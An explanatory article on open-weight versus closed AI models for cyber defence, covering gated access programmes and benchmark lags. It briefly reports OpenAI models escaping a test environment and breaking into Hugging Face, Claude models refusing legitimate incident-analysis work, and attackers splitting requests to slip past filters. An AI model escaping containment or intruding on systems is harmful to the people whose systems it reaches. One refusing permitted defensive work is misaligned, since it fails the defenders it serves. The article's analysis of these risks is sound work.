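# Open-weight AI models as a basis for independent security tools

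## Downloadable models, controlled interfaces and published systems

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known AI products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, use closed models, which run on computers that their developers control and receive customers' requests over the internet. Both kinds of model can now help with computer security by searching software for flaws, writing programs that exploit those flaws, and drafting repairs. A national cyber agency, a hospital or a bank can buy this help from the developer of a closed model, on that developer's terms, or build its own tool from a downloaded model and software that other people have published. Supporters of open release argue that building tools this way gives security capability to states and institutions that would otherwise depend on a few companies.

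### What a download contains

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. During training, an algorithm runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison.

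Running a trained model is called inference. The program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and multiplies those numbers by the weights through many layers to produce a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A usable release therefore needs more than the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if it comes with the complete weights, the tokenizer that splits the text, a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to compute those probabilities for any input. The program doesn't need to contact the developer at any step, so a downloaded model can run without an internet connection.

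### Using an API and running a copy

Customers use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers and receive answers. They never hold the model's weights. If a hospital's security team suspects an intruder in its network and wants a closed model to read the server logs, it has to send those logs outside the hospital.

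| | Closed model through its developer's API | Open-weight model on the hospital's own machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the logs | The developer | Only the hospital |
| Who can refuse the request | The developer, through the model's training, through filters, or by closing the account | Nobody outside; the model's training may produce refusals, but the hospital can retrain it |
| Who can change the model | The developer, for every customer at once | The hospital, for its own copy |
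| Who can withdraw it | The developer | Nobody, once copies exist |
| Who fixes its faults | The developer | The hospital, which must find and install any update itself |

Refusals have already hindered real defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose site is the usual place to publish open models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary that argues for open release, Hugging Face's investigators first tried Anthropic's Claude models. These refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analyzing an attack program the same as launching one. A compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, then helped the investigators work out how the intrusion had happened. This is one incident, and a developer could reduce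 such refusals by loosening the limits for defenders it has vetted.

Control over the API also helps providers detect and stop misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected evidence on this in 2024. Its *Geopolitical Considerations* includes a comment from OpenAI describing how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations. OpenAI argued that with downloaded weights, the same groups could have worked on their own hardware without using OpenAI's systems. NTIA noted, however, that these groups had used closed models, so the existence of open ones does not mean that attackers will prefer them.

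As a middle option, an institution without the hardware that large models need can rent machines from a cloud company and run the open weights there. The cloud company's terms then apply, and the logs are held outside the institution. But the institution can move the same weights to a different host, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose without permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. So that people can exercise those freedoms, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.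 Most open-weight developers do not release the training code or the data. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence restricts how they can be used.

Some critics think even the Initiative asks too little, since it lets developers merely describe data they cannot share. Schneier (2024) objected in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data is its source code, although he granted that some partially open models need a definition of their own. Marcus complained in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that users can run open-weight models or train them further, but cannot see into them or rebuild them as programmers do with open code.

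For a security tool, the weights matter more than the label, because anyone who has them can run and retrain the model, whatever the licence permits. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it. Licence terms probably restrain a cautious hospital far more than an attacker. The missing training data is a bigger loss for defenders, because without it they have more difficulty finding out what else the developer trained the model to do.

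### The model and the system around it

On its own, a model only produces text in response to text or, in some cases, images or sound. It needs other software to do a job. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Engineers call the software that directs a model through a task a harness, or scaffolding. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that directs Anthropic's Claude models in writing programs.

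A harness for finding software flaws might give the model one part of a program at a time and prompt it to list suspected errors. For each one, the harness would run the program in a sealed test environment to check whether the error occurs, then return the result to the model. It would discard the errors it could not confirm and pass the rest to a second round, in which the model proposes repairs and the harness checks that the repaired program still works.

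When engineers publish the architecture of such a system, they publish the code that runs the loop, the prompts (the written instructions the model receives at each step), the connections to ordinary tools such as debuggers, and the test procedures that separate real findings from false ones. All of this is text and is small compared with the weights, so it can be shared even when the weights are not. A laboratory may keep its model closed while a university publishes a harness built around it, and someone else may later attach that harness to an open-weight model. Some companies do the opposite, downloading open weights and keeping their harness secret.

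Outside programmers can build harnesses for a closed model through an API. Brookings is therefore only half right to claim that open weights lead to more harnesses because the provider of a closed system will build only a limited number. But programmers who rely on an API cannot retrain the model beyond what its developer allows, or make sure that it will still be available next year.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

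These tools look for flaws like the one in this invented example. A town library lets its members see their loans online. When a member logs in, the web page requests the loans of member 4127 from the library's server, which sends them. The server checks that the person has logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the person is member 4127.

That missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, here a script that logs in as one member and collects everybody's records. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Here, a single line that compares two membership numbers would be enough. If other libraries use the same software, the patch protects only those that install it.

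Noticing the missing check is the hard part, and it takes the same skill whether the person reading the code wants to steal the records or protect them. Writing an exploit also has a defensive use. The programmers who maintain the library software receive false alarms as well as real ones, and a small working demonstration is the quickest way to convince them that a flaw is real. Bengio and colleagues describe the same overlap in AI systems, which can find a flaw for an attacker or let a defender patch it first. They cite Google's Big Sleep agent, which helped identify a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. Removing the skill from a model to stop attackers would therefore also hinder defenders. The developer instead has to guess the purpose of each request, and it turns away defenders when it guesses too cautiously.

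The library's own programmers have the advantage of access to the source code, which an outside attacker may lack. Bengio and colleagues note that test results from models reading source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the code is hidden. But the attacker needs only one library that has not installed the patch, while the defender has to get the patch to all of them.

### Four tests of independence

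A security tool is independent if its user can run it without a supplier's permission, inspect it, adapt it, and keep it working after the supplier leaves. The first three conditions match freedoms in the Open Source Initiative's definition. The fourth comes from security work, where a tool that stops working during an incident is worse than a weaker one that keeps running.

A tool built on a closed model needs the developer's continuing permission, because every request requires an account that the developer can close. Once users have downloaded an open-weight model, they can use a tool built on it without that permission, if they have machines that can run the model.

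A user who has the weights can test a model privately, as often as they like, and study its internals, which an API does not expose. But the weights are billions of numbers, which are harder to inspect than a program's code. An agency that adopts a foreign model may therefore be unable to rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently under certain conditions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established whether such tampering is feasible in practice.

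Some developers of closed models sell limited retraining through their APIs, but an agency with a downloaded copy can adapt the model much further, for example by training it on the agency's own incident records. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that, for the largest models, this takes substantial computing power and expertise.

Open-weight models are strongest on long-term availability. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) called them "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). But a downloaded copy lacks information about software written after its training unless someone retrains it or connects it to newer information, and its publisher has no duty to release a successor.

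The tests apply to the whole tool, so a tool that uses an open-weight model is not independent if its harness depends on one vendor's online service.

### More hands, or weaker leaders?

The US government has reviewed open weights at length once before, under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. NTIA received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how long open models take to match closed ones, which NTIA's *Recommendations* call the "policymaking runway". The models have changed greatly since then. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, but by mid-2026 the most cyber-capable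 open-weight model that UK AISI had tested was the Chinese GLM-5.2.

NTIA also wrote that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers", and Tse and colleagues list "market deconcentration" among the benefits of release. These statements combine two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that openness gives more people working security capability than APIs do, and the second is that it weakens the position of the few leading laboratories.

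Open-weight models could increase the number of capable users, reduce the lead of the best-equipped ones, or do both. Suppose sixty national agencies with no automated means of finding flaws each acquire a tool as good as the best closed model of six months earlier. Capability has spread, but a laboratory whose current model finds flaws that all sixty tools miss still learns of those flaws first and decides whom to tell. UK AISI measured a similar situation in 2026, when leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months while closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. Conversely, cheap open-weight models could take paying customers away from the leading laboratories without one more ministry gaining the staff to run a security tool.

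In their framework, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to remain concentrated among well-resourced actors, since others lack the computing power and expertise. They do not apply this limit to their list of benefits, although a poor country's cyber agency would need the same computing power and expertise as an attacker. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusions.

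## How access to the strongest cyber models is rationed

Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve their models' strongest security functions for people and organisations they have vetted. This arrangement, usually called gated access, is stricter than an ordinary API account. Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their work. The developer then unlocks some functions, monitors how the customer uses them, and keeps others blocked. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

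### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic expected that other developers would reach the same level before long and that some might be less careful.

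Anthropic therefore gave selected defenders early access to Mythos. The eleven outside launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Policy analysts call giving defenders a capability before everyone else "differential access". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the scheme in those terms and urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk.

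By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) then announced that the project would add about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, bringing membership to about 200. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

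### Mythos and Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind. As late as one week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release.

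The design of Fable's safeguards may explain part of this. Anthropic had described the hard problem as building safeguards that are both strong and precise, so that they stop attackers without getting in defenders' way. Fable's safeguards lack much of that precision. They are classifiers, automated filters that sort requests into permitted and forbidden kinds, and they block whole types of work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists penetration testing (an authorised attack on one's own systems to find weak points) and exploit writing among the blocked tasks. When the filter stops a security request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A hospital's security team that asks Fable for help with a test attack on its own network therefore gets its answer from a less capable model.

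Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in the company's early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, a White House directive banned any foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic responded by pausing both models for all users, including American security teams. It had been preparing to give more businesses access.

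Anthropic called the order an export control directive. American export law has long treated the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may be why the ban also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic and Bloomberg Government differ on who decided to cut off American customers. Anthropic summarised the directive as an order "to suspend all access", whereas Bloomberg Government reported that the order covered only foreign nationals and that the company extended the suspension to Americans. Anthropic probably had little choice in practice, since it could not tell from a business account the nationality of every employee who used it.

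Anthropic restored access in stages. Its product page for the current version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, includes a later notice that the export controls had ended and that Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval. That group did not include the foreign organisations that Anthropic had invited into Glasswing ten days before the directive. By 21 August, Anthropic was running Mythos 5 in a product for business customers, so the suspension had ended for at least some of them within ten weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went on general release on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners.

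### Applying to Anthropic

Glasswing members had been chosen by Anthropic.

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened applications for access to Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened safeguards only on less capable models. It also divided the programme into three tiers and moved existing Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

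| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work unlocked | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
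| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work, and attest that it protects its accounts with more than a password. Red Team Access also requires it to run background checks on staff and use devices it controls. An in-house team must document its organisation's security programme, name its leader and show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Applicants for Specialized Access must show they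 are authorised to test the systems in question and explain what they cannot do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A national cyber agency that wants to protect hospitals it does not run would therefore probably need a second approval for outside work. Under that approval, the agency's staff could use Claude and give the hospitals finished reports, but the hospitals could not send requests to the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let them do so.

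Monitoring continues after approval. Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, though some organisations are exempt. People can read some of this material. Anthropic does not offer the programme to most customers on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock does not yet support human review of exchanges that the automated monitors flag. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's assurances that it logs every instance of human access and does not train models on the data.

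Even approved customers have some requests refused. Certain activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding), are forbidden in every tier. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

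OpenAI started earlier, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence. OpenAI makes the answers and declarations in a customer's application part of the contract. In the spring it grouped its security models and tools under the name Daybreak, and in August it reorganised access into two tiers, Blue and Red.

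Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but leaves the refusals that come from the model's training. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has built specifically for security work and trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, each model completed. Admission to Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on these requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only the most sensitive requests, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with everyday tasks such as investigating an intrusion or checking a repair.

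Applicants to either tier go through identity checks, accept limits on use and agree to monitoring. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in.

OpenAI released its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November to selected Red customers and promised to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model is a version of OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, trained for authorised vulnerability research, and that OpenAI rated its cyber capability "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework. By default, requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved. The company also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the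 customer is authorised to do, and limits requests that could severely harm essential services.

Astra refuses some security requests. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms it on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. An Astra user outside Daybreak therefore gets more refusals and a model with less training for security work.

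### Wider access by November

By late November 2026, many more defenders could use these models than in April. An independent researcher or the volunteer maintainer of a small open-source project could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access. The model cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview.

Both companies also let customers benefit from a restricted model without operating it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested repairs has much less opportunity to do so. Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, works this way. The customer selects code for Mythos to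 examine and receives a list of suspected flaws, each with a severity rating and a proposed fix. A person must approve every repair. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme.

OpenAI similarly provides access through security vendors. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that vetted vendors could build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the participants. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals are in Daybreak. It is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that have little money.

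Institutions outside the United States also benefited, though on less certain terms. When OpenAI launched Daybreak, the European Commission confirmed that EU cyber teams would receive GPT-5.5-Cyber to evaluate and perhaps deploy, according to *OpenAI Launches Daybreak to Challenge Anthropic’s Mythos in Cyber Defense*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Anthropic's application rules include a route for government teams and list no nationality requirement. They accept CHECK, a British accreditation for testing firms, as well as American ones. But a foreign central bank that wanted Specialized Access to test its payment system would have to go through a review in which the US government takes part.

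### Time and oversight

Supporters of gating can point to the flaws that defenders found before attackers had a comparable model. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April without adequate safeguards, criminals could have begun searching the same code on the same day as its maintainers. Glasswing's first partners instead had about two months of exclusive access, and the 10,000 serious flaws they reported suggest that they used the time to look for them.

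Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming, reporting and patching them. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. On that forecast, defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027, and anyone with a comparable model could then exploit the flaws that remained unpatched.

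The other benefit of storing records is oversight. An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless, and a filter that judges them one at a time may let them all through. Stored records let the developer connect the requests afterwards and close the account. They also create a risk for honest customers, because a team that uses Mythos to examine its own code may be giving Anthropic descriptions of unfixed flaws. Anthropic is developing a system that would store this data on the customer's own infrastructure, but had not made it generally available by the start of December.

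### Who decides

The case against gating is that a few firms and one government choose who is protected. Anthropic estimates that most Glasswing partners' code could expose 100 million people. Choosing partners on that basis is a sensible way to fill a limited number of places, but it favours large vendors. A hospital in a small country benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but nobody in Glasswing has a reason to examine the booking system that a local firm wrote for it. Claude Security could examine that code if the hospital can pay and Anthropic keeps offering the service.

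Selling through vendors brings in more customers without adding many independent suppliers. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and are also in OpenAI's partner programme. A smaller institution that buys protection from one of them depends on both the vendor and the laboratory that supplies it.

The June suspension is the strongest evidence for this side. Anthropic had vetted its Mythos customers and the public had only the filtered Fable, yet both groups lost access because of a government decision about foreign nationals. A national agency that had built its incident response around either model would have had to work without it for weeks, even if it had followed all the rules. Access widened in November, but the risk remains because Anthropic still controls all access to Mythos and that access is subject to American export law.

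Security researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own figures support the claim that Blue is restrictive, since it completed only 2% of the advanced requests. But attackers gain an advantage only if an open-weight model that accepts such requests can also carry them out.

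## How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

By mid-2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well on security tests as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. This capability lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it on a given test. The lag is relevant to the researchers' complaint about Daybreak Blue, and a ministry without access to Mythos can use it to estimate how long it would have to wait for a downloadable equivalent.

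### Counting the months

The lag is the time between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earliest closed model that scored as high on the same test. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Its results on cyber tests were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so GLM-5.2 was about four months behind.

Two models rarely get exactly the same score, and testers deal with this in different ways. Britain's AISI looks for the closed model with the most similar results. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines the results of many tests into one number per model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method, item response theory, which comes from the scoring of exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. CAISI assumes that the model solves the task with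 probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

and then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the actual results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On the scale that CAISI uses in its charts, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve that same task about 91% of the time. The method can compare models that did not all take the same tests, but the estimate is rough for a model that took only one.

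The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when closed models are improving faster. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long, and a model seven months ahead, 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend, so the same lag probably meant a larger gap after April.

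### Why estimates differ

The size of the gap depends most on the task. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. On AISI's short security tasks, it was five months behind. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not a leader in cyber skills even at its release.

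Results also depend on how many tokens testers let a model use, since more tokens let it try more approaches and correct more mistakes. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured this effect using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. With two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports these results and Lyptus' estimate that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so on its measure open models could manage tasks about half as long as closed ones could.

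A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting the best out of it. When CAISI ran mathematics tests for its GLM-5.2 report, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Developers know what helps their own models perform well and have every reason to use it. Outside testers often lack this knowledge, so they may underestimate an unfamiliar model.

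Finally, government testers usually switch off the closed models' external filters, which is the right choice for measuring what the models can do. But the public gets the filtered versions, which are less useful for security work than the test scores suggest.

### Seventy short tasks and a long attack

AISI published its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and compared them with closed models it had already tested. AISI considered both open-weight models candidates for the strongest in cyber when they came out.

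For the first part, AISI used 70 short tasks from a set of 96, because it had older results for those 70. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites, and cryptography. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice, about 1–3 years in security | 25 |
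| Practitioner, 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert, 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. The token limit can change scores a lot, but it doesn't seem to have distorted which models matched.

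The second part used cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI reported one in detail, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

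GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or had trouble sticking to a long plan. This matters to tool builders because a better harness might help with planning but is less likely to supply missing knowledge.

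AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. The ranges also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Combining the two parts, AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The earlier figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check how much the gap has narrowed. A bigger limitation is that all the closed models in these matches came out between November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

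### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 against the April models

CAISI finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and also found that Opus 4.6 was the closest match on cyber tasks. Across all subjects, the closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall.

Scores on individual tests show how far the newest closed models had pulled ahead. CAISI used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It does not have to find the flaw. The score depends on how serious the exploit is, from crashing the program to running any code on the machine.

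GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also gave the models hard capture-the-flag problems, which involve breaking a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of these, while GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%.

A week after the GLM-5.2 assessment, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service, with the weights to follow by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and reported that it was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

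| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model reached full code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is three points higher here than in CAISI's own report a few days earlier, so small differences between tables don't mean much. The gap between 32% and 76% is far too large to be explained by such variation.

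Kimi K3 also completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, and AISI had recorded it finishing in six of ten runs. Kimi K3 caught up 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview if one completion counts as a match, but it had not caught up if a match requires a similar completion rate. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert this result into a lag in months, and they based their overall estimate for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone because of how the model was hosted.

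Neither CAISI nor AISI sells models, but CAISI is part of the US government, which restricts exports of American AI and treats Chinese developers as rivals. A finding that Chinese models lag is therefore welcome to US officials. AISI agrees with CAISI on the match for GLM-5.2, which is some reassurance, although the two institutes work closely together.

### The tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to noze's commentary on the launch, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it judged the model too capable at finding and exploiting flaws to release them immediately. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. The two-week delay puts the release of the weights at about 28 August.

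GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training, the additional training that a developer applies to a finished base model. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the page that accompanies the weights, reports that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% within two months. An open-weight developer can evidently catch up considerably without paying for a new base model.

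Z.ai's other scores depend heavily on the task. CyberGym uses 1,507 tasks to measure how well a model can find known flaws in software. GLM-5.3 did not trail on this test, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% for Anthropic's best model in the comparison and 83.6% for OpenAI's. But DeepSeek's latest model scored 83.3%, and with all four models within about a point of each other, CyberGym can no longer separate strong models very well.

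Each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks requires a working exploit. GLM-5.3 completed 105 with two hours per task and 130 with six hours, while the best closed model completed 216 and 293. The extra time widened the gap from 111 tasks to 163. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that Z.ai acknowledges GLM-5.3 is better at reviewing code and at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

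Z.ai wants customers, so its own scores need some caution. On ExploitBench, it describes only how it ran GLM-5.3, and its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those from the joint government test exactly. It may be comparing its own carefully prepared run with runs by other people. It may also have mislabeled Anthropic's model. Z.ai's page attributes a score of 78.0% to Fable 5, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes it to Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable's filters block exploit writing, so the score more likely belongs to Mythos 5.

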